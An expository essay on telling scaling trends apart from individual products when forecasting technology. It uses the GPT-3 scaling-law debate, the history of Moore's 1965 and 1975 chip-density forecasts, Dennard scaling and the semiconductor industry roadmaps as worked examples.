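# Distinguishing scaling trends from individual products when forecasting technology progress

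## The difference between a trend and a product

Technology forecasters often plot the performance of successive products against date or cost and extend the line. Whether this gives a good forecast depends on whether the line reflects a trend, which is a regular relation between a measure of performance and time or input that holds across successive products. A single product or training run is one data point. People confuse the two when they take an unimpressive product for the end of a trend, or an impressive one for the start of a trend that does not exist.

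People judged GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, both as a product and as part of a trend. A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. That was about 117 times as many as GPT-2, its predecessor from the year before, which had 1.5 billion.

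GPT-3 looked modest as a product. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced it, reported its results on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with fixed scoring rules. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, while BERT-Large, a much smaller and older model, averaged 69.0 and the best system of the day averaged 89.0. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because BERT-Large had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on 125,000 examples from the benchmark, whereas GPT-3 got 32 examples of each task in its prompt and no further training. But a buyer comparing scores would not have cared much about that difference. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that most people scoffed at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate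 gains on benchmarks.

GPT-3 was also one data point in a series. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens of text, and plotted each model's loss against its training compute. Loss is a language model's average error when it predicts the next token, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A usual approximation is six operations per parameter per training token, which for GPT-3 comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

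Four months earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had shown that loss fell along a regular curve as compute rose. Brown and colleagues found that the GPT-3 models followed that curve over a further hundredfold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

Branwen thought this was the most important news. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he explained that he had expected the curves to bend somewhere near 100 billion parameters. Other groups had published increasingly large models since GPT-2, and their results had suggested to him that returns were already starting to diminish. GPT-3 went well past that size and the curve did not bend. He therefore argued that it made sense to aim for trillions of parameters, because the training would cost a lot for a machine-learning project but little compared with what governments and big science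 spend. He also thought the benchmarks did not measure the most interesting thing about GPT-3, its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. He acknowledged a gap in his argument, which was that nobody could tell what abilities each further drop in loss would bring.

The opposing view came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". Its complaint was that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had counted as an advance because it showed what a much larger model could do when few people knew, and by 2020 everybody in the field knew. The SuperGLUE result was mediocre. A plot of that score against the number of examples in the prompt rose after the first example and then ran nearly flat, which did not look much like a model learning as it went along. (Branwen remembered general scoffing; nostalgebraist wrote the post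 because of a worry about general hype.)

Most of that is a judgement on a product, but the argument in the comments turned to trends. One reader objected that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that scale would bring more impressive and more general abilities, and had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist granted that existing trends continued up to 175 billion parameters, but while loss fell smoothly, scores on individual tasks did not improve smoothly. On some tasks, scores levelled off well below those of fine-tuned systems. On others, they varied so much that further scaling might help a lot or hardly at all.

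Another commenter thought the same bouncing curves showed thresholds, with little or no progress among the small models and then a sharp rise at the largest, as had happened with arithmetic. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and still saw noise. The graphs probably could not have settled the disagreement. Each had a single point at 175 billion parameters, the next largest model had 13 billion, and we would expect a lone high point at the end of a noisy curve under either reading.

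nostalgebraist put the disagreement more exactly in a long draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The draft accepts that loss will go on falling with scale. It accepts that the fall could continue until only the randomness of text itself remains, and that a model which got that far would need a large fraction of all human abilities. The part it disputes is the speed. Perhaps ten times the scale makes a model noticeably more capable, or perhaps a noticeable gain takes a factor that nobody could ever pay for.

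The best evidence in the draft is that BERT-Large, once fine-tuned, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks both were tested on, despite being some 500 times smaller. So either prompting had failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or making the model 500 times larger had improved it very little. A few months later, nostalgebraist added notes that weaken this evidence a bit, citing early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, in which some abilities did appear abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

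Better models replaced GPT-3 years ago, and opinion changed long before that. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, describes participants who found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several of them expected the trend to continue in much larger models. In 2020, nostalgebraist had written that the GPT-3 paper was about as uninteresting as such papers get, but later withdrew that claim because it is worth knowing what happens after so large a jump in scale, even if nothing new happens. nostalgebraist did not withdraw the post's criticism of the few-example tests.

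In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen also reviews his own old forecasts, and the mistake he rates as most important was about products. He had written in 2022 that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, but the success of ChatGPT then panicked them into doing it. He could have predicted every point on the loss curve correctly and still been wrong about what the companies would release.

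### Where a product sits depends on the chart

The frontier is the best value of a measure that any product has reached at a given date or cost. GPT-3 was on the frontier by some measures and well below it by others. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues reported 86.4% for GPT-3 with examples in the prompt, against a previous best of 68.0%. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 trailed the best system by 17 points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks but not on all.

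A chart of the SuperGLUE frontier would therefore omit GPT-3, while a chart of loss against training compute would show it at the far end, as the most informative point. Both charts are correct, but they measure different things, and a forecaster has to know which one is relevant to the question. Usually the question is about a downstream task, meaning a task people care about, such as answering questions or writing code, rather than predicting the next token. Hardly anyone wants a lower loss for its own sake, but people plot loss because it is easier to measure and far more predictable than downstream performance.

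A single score can also mislead because of how the test was run. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later pointed to an experimenter who had closed half the gap by rewording the prompt, with no extra training. The score depended on the prompt, so it didn't show the limit of what models of that size can do.

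### Straight lines and logarithmic axes

Charts of technological progress mostly use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Two quite different relations appear as straight lines on such charts.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 8 in three years and to 1,024 in ten. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, as in Gordon Moore's 1965 chart of the number of components on a computer chip.

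A power law in an input changes by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in that input. It takes two logarithmic axes to make it straight, and the slope of the line then gives the exponent. Formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or training compute go by the name of scaling laws, and most of them are power laws, sometimes with a constant added for the loss that no amount of scale removes. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the form

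L = k × C^(−0.050)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. Ten raised to the power −0.050 is about 0.89, so ten times the compute takes about 11% off the loss. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and gains a little less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the formula held that far.

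All of this looks like steady progress on the chart because a straight line does not show how fast the required resources grow. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, so 117 times the parameters should cut the loss by about 30%, provided training data is not the bottleneck. Benchmark scores are not loss, so the comparison with GPT-3's results is only rough, but the trend does predict a moderate gain from a very large increase in size. The critics who scoffed at GPT-3 for this were describing the trend fairly accurately, which is not evidence against it.

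The other difference between the two relations, which matters more for forecasting, is that only the exponential includes time. If a developer's compute grows tenfold every two years, an 11% fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute becomes an 11% fall every two years. If the money for more compute runs out, progress stops, even though the power law can still hold exactly.

### Record, fit and forecast

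People tend to make three claims at once when they show a curve, and the claims need different evidence.

The most modest claim is a record of how particular products scored. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, whether or not any trend exists. Records can be wrong, however. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but later discovered that a bug had left some in, and they could not afford to train the model again. Instead, they estimated how much the overlap had inflated the scores and marked or left out the results they trusted least.

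A fit is the stronger claim that a given measure follows a given formula over the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues found such a fit over a very wide range, eight orders of magnitude of compute. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating any such law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

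A fitted curve is a forecast only when it is extrapolated, meaning used outside the range of the data behind it. Extrapolating assumes that the formula will hold for products that nobody has built yet. In January 2020, the largest models that Kaplan and colleagues had trained had about 1.5 billion parameters, and they were extrapolating when they expected larger ones to keep improving. By May, a larger model had been trained and its results had confirmed part of that forecast. The new point could have landed well above the line but did not, so it was much better evidence for the trend than a closer fit to the old models would have been.

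GPT-3 was evidence for the scaling law only over the range it covered. The next hundredfold increase was still an extrapolation, though better supported than before. Kaplan and colleagues, who had found the law, wrote that they had no solid theory of why it held, which made it difficult to know when to trust it. They also wrote that the curve must level off eventually, because text contains some randomness that no model can predict, and that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

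Someone who has a curve and wants a forecast from it therefore has these questions to answer:

- Does the fit hold, and over what range?
- Does the measure on the chart predict success at the tasks people care about?
- Do the plotted models form a comparable series, or do they differ in other ways besides scale?
- When will the inputs arrive?
- How wrong could the result be?

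## How chip density came to be read as a trend

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of semiconductor components. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on one piece of silicon. The fullest chips then held about 60. Moore (1965) forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number would be 65,000 by 1975.

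In 1965, Gordon Moore forecast chip density by extrapolating from five data points, and he came within about a factor of two. He forecast again in 1975, with many more points and a much better idea of where the growth came from. His main error in the second forecast was trusting a few products his own company was about to release.

### Why each year had a cheapest chip

Moore started with the cost of making chips. Chip makers process round slices of silicon called wafers, cut each wafer into chips, and package the chips that work. A chip with ten components costs about as much to process and package as a chip with five, so each component costs about half as much. Moore wrote that simple circuits in general come close to this pattern, so with three times as many components, each one costs about a third as much.

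Adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component only up to a point, because any added component can be defective and a single defect can ruin the chip. Beyond that point, the yield (the share of chips that work) falls faster than the component count rises, so the cost per working component goes back up.

Suppose, for example, that a chip costs $10 to make however many components it has, that each component works 98% of the time, and that the chip works only if all its components do. With 10 components, 82% of chips work, and each component on a working chip costs $1.22. With 50, only 36% work, but the cost per component falls to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2% work, and the cost rises to $2.84. The cost per component is lowest at about 50 components. If the manufacturer improves the process so that each component works 99.9% of the time, the lowest cost falls below 3 cents, at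 about 1,000 components.

Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The most economical number of components rose as manufacturing improved. Better manufacturing helps every design that a factory makes, so Moore had a reason to expect the growth to outlast any particular chip.

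Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled reasoning that the most complex chip available at any time would not be much more complex than the cheapest one, because costs rise so steeply past the minimum. He could therefore plot the component counts of real devices as a stand-in for the complexity at which costs were lowest. The counts had roughly doubled every year, and he extended the line for ten more years. Ten doublings take 60 components to about 61,000. His forecast of 65,000 matches sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959, where his line began.

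The cost estimates alone would have given a lower forecast. Growth from 50 to 1,000 components per chip in five years is a factor of 20, and the same growth over the next five would give only 20,000 by 1975. Moore wrote in 1995 that he had not expected much precision and mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future.

Moore checked for physical obstacles to his forecast of 65,000 components on a chip. At the spacing manufacturers already used, 500 components would fit along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Heat looked manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. He also saw no fundamental limit on yields, and raising them needed only engineering effort. The forecast therefore didn't depend on a new invention.

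### The five points

The 1965 article did not name the devices on its chart. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the first was a single transistor from 1959. It was the first transistor made by Fairchild's planar process, which became the basis for making chips. The next few devices were from Fairchild's Micrologic family of circuits. The last had about 60 components and existed only in Fairchild's laboratory, though the company planned to introduce it soon.

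Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified the likely devices by matching a sheet of Moore's notepaper with a photograph of seven chips that his colleague Harry Sello had prepared for one of Moore's talks in 1967. The counts below come mostly from EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The last column shows an exact doubling every year from 1959.

| Year | Probable device | Components | Yearly doubling |
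|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register (not on the 1965 chart) | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array (not on the 1965 chart) | 264 | 256 |

The fit is very close, but some of the identifications are uncertain. Sello's photograph shows a 33-component chip for 1963, while the chart's point for that year is at about 18. Laws suspects that Sello could not find the original chip and used a more complex one made with the same technology. For the 1962 circuit, EEJournal counts 7 components, while Moore counted 10 in 1995.

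A difference of three components, negligible on a modern chip, greatly changes a forecast based on these early circuits. A line through the 1962 and 1965 circuits alone reaches about 67,000 components in 1975 if the first had 7 components, and about 20,000 if it had 10. Moore's line was less sensitive to that count because it also used the 1959 transistor, which anyone would count as one component, although it was not a chip.

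Laws (2015) points out in *Moore's Law@50* that Moore's line went through just five data points, which recorded what Fairchild's engineers had achieved. Both facts weaken the forecast, because six years of rapid improvement at one company might only show how fast that company was getting started, and Moore was extending the line over a longer period than the data covered.

In 2006, Moore described more basic doubts that potential customers had about integrated circuits. Customers could no longer test each transistor separately, and the circuits performed worse and cost more than ones built from individual components. Customers also doubted that manufacturers could make enough integrated circuits. Only 10 to 20% of the transistors made at the time worked, so critics reasoned that a circuit with eight transistors would work 0.2⁸ of the time, or about once in 390,000 attempts.

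That is the same calculation as in the example above, with a much lower success rate. It assumes that every transistor on a chip fails independently and as often as transistors made separately. That assumption was wrong by 1965, when Moore reported that ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable with those of individual devices.

Industry insiders were not much better at judging what was plausible. Moore recalled a panel of chip executives in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, when Moore's group was struggling to make a handful. Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a processed wafer would cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would process 3,000 wafers a year for a total of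 $30,000, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous. The industry later reached Knowles's figure, and Haggerty's was far too low.

Data from the next ten years resolved most of the objections to the chart. Moore kept adding the most complex chips available commercially, and they fell close to his line. They included memory as well as logic, and they used both bipolar and MOS transistors, which work and are made quite differently. Moore had also left Fairchild and co-founded Intel. If the curve had recorded only Fairchild's early progress, there would have been no reason to expect it to continue through all these changes.

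The most complex device on the 1975 chart was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the 65,000 Moore had forecast. Complexity had doubled nine times in ten years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* gives the same count. The forecast was good for a line through five points, but it would have been too inaccurate for anyone designing a product around a 65,000-component chip.

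### Splitting the growth into parts

Yearly doubling implied that chip complexity had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided this growth into three contributions.

The most complex chips had about 20 times the area of the first planar transistor. Components had also become smaller, because manufacturers could draw finer lines on the silicon. Lines had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and the area of a component depends on the square of its width. From a fitted curve, Moore estimated that density had increased 32-fold over the whole period. Larger chips and finer lines together account for a 640-fold increase (20 × 32) in components per chip. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Engineers had found ways to isolate components from each other in less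 space and had reduced the share of the chip taken up by wiring and gaps.

These factors multiply, so the fair way to compare them is to count doublings.

| Contribution | Factor, 1959 to 1975 | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

Moore wrote in 1975 that cleverness had contributed more than either of the other two factors, though it contributed less than the two combined. His later accounts are less precise. In 1995 he recalled attributing half of the progress to cleverness, but added that, looked at closely, the other two factors contributed "more like 60 percent". He had not thought the data good enough to insist on the difference. The 1975 figures put the combined share of those two factors at 58%.

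He then asked whether each contribution could continue. Chips could keep getting larger as long as manufacturers kept reducing defect density, and he saw enough commercial reason for them to do so. Lines could also keep getting finer for a long time, because experimental devices smaller than a micrometre already worked. That left room for at least as much improvement as in the previous fifteen years.

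Moore expected the gains from cleverness, unlike those from larger chips and finer lines, to run out. The newest chip on his chart was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores information as small packets of charge and passes them from one position to the next. It needs no electrical contacts inside the storage area, so its active parts sit side by side with almost no wasted space. Moore thought better packing could increase complexity by at most another factor of four. After that, only larger chips and finer lines would increase it, and he expected complexity to double about every two years.

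Moore's two-year figure came from rounding. Larger chips and finer lines had together contributed a factor of 640 over sixteen years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. Moore got two years by assuming that cleverness had provided exactly half the growth. In 1995 he noted that the actual slope after 1975 had been very close to the combined rate from larger chips and finer lines, a little steeper than a doubling every two years.

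I would not expect anyone to have predicted this slowdown from the chart alone.

The points up to 1975 still fit yearly doubling, with no sign of a slowdown. Ten more years of yearly doubling from 32,000 components would have given about 33 million by 1985, while doubling every two years gives about 1 million. Moore's forecast of several million was too high, but it was much closer than an extension of the yearly doubling, because he knew that one source of the growth was nearly exhausted.

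The two remaining contributions, finer lines and larger chips, also continued for a long time. In 1995 he found that line width had stayed almost exactly on its earlier curve and that chip area had grown only slightly more slowly than before.

A regular past was not enough by itself, though. In the same 1975 talk Moore remarked that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would probably continue to grow. A colleague at Intel later worked out what this implied for the year 2000, which was a wafer 57 inches across. When Moore told the story in 2006, the industry was using wafers of 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. (He had been wrong in the other direction too. Around 1959 he had argued that yields would drop to zero on any wafer larger than three-quarters of an inch.)

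### The memory chips that never arrived

Moore's own analysis suggested that growth should slow almost immediately, but his 1975 projection kept the yearly doubling for about five more years before changing to a doubling every two years. The possible further factor of four from cleverness gives some support for the delay, since it would have lasted just under five years at the earlier pace of such gains. Moore later gave a different reason for the delay, which does not appear in the 1975 paper.

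Moore knew what Intel planned to release. By his account in 1995, the company already sold a 16-kilobit CCD memory, had a 64-kilobit one almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. He counted two components per bit, so the two unreleased chips would have had about 130,000 and 520,000 components. Yearly doubling from the 32,000 components of 1975 reaches those numbers in 1977 and 1979. If both chips had come out on time, they would have kept the industry doubling yearly for most of the five years after 1975.

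Engineers had begun to see occasional random errors in memory chips and traced them to alpha particles, a form of radiation that the packaging material gave off. One particle could release enough charge in the silicon to wipe out a stored bit. Charge-coupled devices (CCDs) were especially vulnerable because they are so sensitive to radiation, which is also why they make good image sensors. Intel used its CCD memories to study the problem and never introduced another one, and the slope of the chip density trend changed immediately.

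We can calculate the error by assuming a clean change from one rate to the other. Moore's projection had five doublings between 1975 and 1980, a factor of 32. Doubling every two years gives two and a half doublings, a factor of about 5.7. The projection for 1980 was therefore too high by a factor of 32 ÷ 5.7, which is also about 5.7. With a doubling every 21 months, it was too high by a factor of a little over four.

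After 1980 the projected and actual lines rose at about the same rate, so the gap between them did not close, and any level of complexity Moore projected for the 1980s would arrive about five years late. He had misjudged when the growth rate would change, and someone planning a factory or a computer would have needed that date as well as the new rate.

"I knew too much," Moore wrote in 2006. That is a fair description, but knowing about unreleased products had not hurt his 1965 forecast. The last point on that year's chart represented a device that nobody could buy yet, and the other four points already supported the line. In 1975 he relied on unreleased chips to predict when the slope would change, against the evidence from the rest of his analysis. Those chips all came from one company and used one technology, so a single flaw was enough to remove all of them.

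### Which chips got onto the chart

Moore meant his line to describe what this report calls the frontier, not the average chip. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, Moore (1979) called it essentially the envelope of complexity growth, drawn through some of the most complex circuits available commercially at each date. Most circuits fell well below it.

Moore's chart has a gap between 1965 and 1968. He explained that it was difficult to identify any products from those years whose complexity came close to the limit of the time. Manufacturers could make more complex chips, but they didn't know which ones to make. Larger circuits needed more external connections than the packages of the day could provide. They also tended to be so specialised that each customer would want a different design, in numbers too small to pay for the design work.

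With calculators and memory, the industry again had products that used what its factories could do. A calculator needed only about four chips in 40-pin packages and sold in large numbers. Memory was useful in almost any computer, in whatever quantity would fit on a chip.

Leaving out products because they fall short of the limit is risky if the main evidence for the limit is the line itself, since a forecaster could then drop any disappointing year from the chart without counting it against the trend. The chart is still credible because later products returned to the line. If the underlying manufacturing had stalled between 1965 and 1968, the memory chips of the early 1970s would have landed well below the line.

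The gap may also be less of a problem than Moore's explanation suggests. Laws found that the Fairchild chips of 1966 and 1967 in Sello's photograph are in line with the projection. The evidence is weak, because there is only one chip for each year and the 1967 chip's count is an estimate from a photograph. The 1967 chip was a gate array, a standard block of circuitry that the manufacturer wires differently for each customer. In 1979 Moore described such efforts from the period as generally unsuccessful. That may be why he left the chip out, but it would not explain why he omitted the 1966 one.

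These qualifications got lost as the chart became famous. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reproduced the chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* in 1977. Moore's caption had specified "complex integrated circuits", while Noyce's referred only to circuit complexity. A reader of Noyce's version could easily conclude that chips in general had doubled in complexity every year without interruption.

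In 1979 Moore plotted every product Intel had introduced in the previous two years. Few came close to the limit on complexity, and many fell short of it by large factors. Memory chips were the most complex, while microprocessors and the more complex chips that support them clustered at a lower level. Intel could have made devices like these microprocessors and support chips two or three times more complex, but did not know what useful product they would be.

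A single firm or type of chip can remain far below the frontier while the frontier keeps rising on schedule. Someone using Moore's line in 1977 to predict Intel's next product would usually have predicted far too complex a chip, but could have predicted the largest memory chip on the market quite successfully.

Memory chips later became the usual measure of the trend. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, consists of the same small cell repeated many times, so it is relatively easy to design, and manufacturers could sell as much as they could fit on a chip. Successive DRAMs are therefore much easier to compare than a logic gate from 1962 and a counter from 1965. When Moore extended his chart in 1995, he used only DRAMs and microprocessors.

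An exponential curve fitted to the density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s doubles about every 26 months and explains 76% of the variation. This is much better evidence of a regular trend than five points from one company, but about a quarter of the variation remains unexplained even within one product type.

The fit uses transistors per square millimetre, whereas Moore's charts used components per chip. Chips were getting larger over the same period, so the number of transistors on a whole DRAM would have doubled in less than 26 months. Both figures must be converted to the same measure before they can show whether the industry was ahead of or behind Moore's two-year forecast.

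People have used the name "Moore's law" for several different trends. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components on the cheapest chip, and his 1975 forecast was about the number on the most complex one. In popular versions, computer speed doubles every 18 months. By 1995, Moore observed, people applied the term to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Someone could therefore correctly report that Moore's law was holding on one measure while the industry was falling behind on another.

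## What sustained the density trend and which parts of it ended

For about thirty years after Moore's 1975 forecast, most of the measures that people called Moore's law improved together. Chips held more transistors, ran faster and cost less per transistor, so it made little difference which of these a forecaster plotted. The number of transistors in a given area is still rising, but clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, has been flat for about twenty years, and the cost per transistor has probably stopped falling.

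### Why a smaller transistor was also a better one

The transistors that came to dominate chips are switches. A voltage on a terminal called the gate makes a channel in the silicon conduct, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. Shortening only the channel makes the gate lose control over when the switch turns on. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to shrink the whole device and keep it working, a method engineers call Dennard scaling.

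The rule is to divide every length by the same factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and to divide every voltage by k as well. (The concentration of impurities in the silicon has to rise by k.) The rest follows step by step:

- The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed as before.
- Each unit of the channel's width therefore carries the same current. The width is k times smaller, so the current falls by k.
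- Capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by one volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- The delay is the time the current takes to deliver that charge, which is capacitance × voltage ÷ current, or (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k. The transistor switches k times faster.
- Power is voltage × current, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much.
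- Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the power per square millimetre does not change.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor k for one generation of chips. Scaling transistors by this factor fits twice as many in the same area and makes each run about 40% faster on half the power, without making the chip hotter.

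Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5. They shortened the transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1, thinned its insulator from 100 nanometres to 20, and measured how current varied with voltage. When the voltage and current scales were both reduced fivefold, the curves were close to those of the full-size device. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, since they were unsure of the channel lengths, and better data showed that electrons moved about 10% less easily in the small devices. Still, the rule worked. It applied to any circuit built from these transistors and could be applied again to the scaled-down circuit.

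### The parts that did not shrink

In their 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues also identified the problem that current leakage would cause. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. This leakage falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which the transistor turns on, and how steeply it falls depends on temperature, not size. Suppose the current drops tenfold for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 volts and its gate at zero, a transistor leaks a hundred-thousandth of its current at the threshold. Halving the threshold to 0.25 volts makes it leak about 300 times as much. Dennard and colleagues considered cooling the chips to compensate, but concluded that designers of room-temperature devices would have to accept the problem. They were mainly concerned about memory circuits, which lose their data when charge leaks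 away.

Wires were the other problem. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so signals take as long as before to travel along it, even though the transistors at either end get faster.

According to the National Research Council's formula, power density is proportional to the product of the number of gates per unit area, the capacitance of each gate, the clock rate and the square of the voltage. (A gate here is a small circuit of a few transistors.) Under Dennard's rule, those factors multiply to k² × 1/k × k × 1/k² = 1, so power density stays constant. Once leakage stops designers from lowering the voltage, the last factor disappears and power density rises by a factor of k², doubling every generation. Even if designers also hold the clock rate constant, power density still rises by 40% (a factor of k).

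Something similar had happened once before, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when supply voltages stayed at 5 volts for compatibility while features shrank from about 2 micrometres to 0.5. With a k of 4, the same formula gives a 16-fold increase in power density if clock rates rose as the rule allowed. Manufacturers then began to lower the voltage, but the National Research Council notes that power density kept rising. Under the rule, power density would have stayed constant, but real processors had been departing from the rule for years before the problem became severe.

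Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as the magazine Asterisk noted in an article on hardware and AI. An Intel talk reported by the industry site SemiWiki dated the end of the first era of scaling to 2005. By then, the insulating layer in transistors could hardly be made any thinner. In 2006 Moore described one only 1.2 nanometres thick, a couple of molecular layers, through which electrons leaked by quantum tunnelling. Intel had an experimental replacement that was 3 nanometres thick, worked better electrically and cut the leakage more than a hundredfold. New materials of this kind helped transistors keep shrinking, but clock speeds stayed flat.

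The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that density could not have risen for decades without Dennard's rule, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is reasonable for the period when clock speeds were also rising. But density has risen for another twenty years without the rule, because designers hold the clock rate down and avoid running every part of the chip at once.

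A forecaster could not have told from the fit which trend would end. An exponential curve through microprocessor speeds up to the mid-1990s, in millions of instructions per second, explained 97% of the variation, against 76% for memory chip density. But instructions per second depend heavily on clock speed, so the trend with the better fit was about to lose its main source of growth. Thirty years before that happened, Dennard and colleagues had published the physical reason to expect it.

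### A schedule that everyone could aim at

Dennard's rule explains why each shrink was worth making, but not when it would happen. Shrinks came at regular intervals because of competition and, later, planning.

Memory chips show how the competition worked. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme, with the government paying 40% of the cost. Most American firms built new techniques into the next generation of memory, the 64-kilobit DRAM, to get a head start on the generation after it, and ran into problems that delayed them. The Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

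Before the Japanese firms entered, a delay at a few American companies could have delayed the whole generation, because nobody else could supply enough chips. Afterwards, more firms were making chips, in more than one country and with different methods. The 64-kilobit generation arrived on time even though many of the companies that expected to lead it were late. Extending the trend would have given about the right date, even though those companies' plans turned out to be wrong.

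Manufacturing equipment needed more deliberate coordination. Making a chip takes many steps, using machines from many specialised suppliers. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until the light-sensitive coatings, etching tools and inspection equipment can handle those lines too, and a supplier that is ready three years early has spent its money too soon. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, therefore organised a national roadmap in 1992 that listed what each manufacturing step would have to achieve and by when. In 1998 the association joined with its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to produce an international version, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. By the 2003 edition, 936 companies had people in its working groups, and the roadmap covered about the next fifteen years. A maker of etching tools could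 look up the generation due in six years and design for it, knowing that the other suppliers were working to the same date.

The roadmap described generations of technology, not any company's chips. It carried a disclaimer saying so, which its successor kept. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Executive Summary* (2022) is "without regard to any commercial considerations pertaining to individual products or equipment". Leaving out products probably made it easier for competitors to contribute, since the roadmap didn't commit any of them to a product. It also meant that the roadmap could be right about a generation even when a particular company missed it.

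Moore recalled that at first nobody in the industry analysed the pace explicitly. Then people noticed that a new generation arrived about every three years with double the density of the last, and they deliberately tried to continue the pattern. The roadmap made three years the official goal. Once everyone knew the goal, companies started aiming for two years to get ahead of each other, so the trend towards smaller features sped up.

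### Three accounts of the cause

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained that economists and sociologists treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory, studying its effects but not its causes. On that view, the technology itself determines the pace, and each improvement makes the next one possible at a rate that nobody chooses. Moore's recollection is hard to reconcile with this, because when the industry moved from three-year generations to two-year ones, people's awareness of the schedule had changed and silicon had not.

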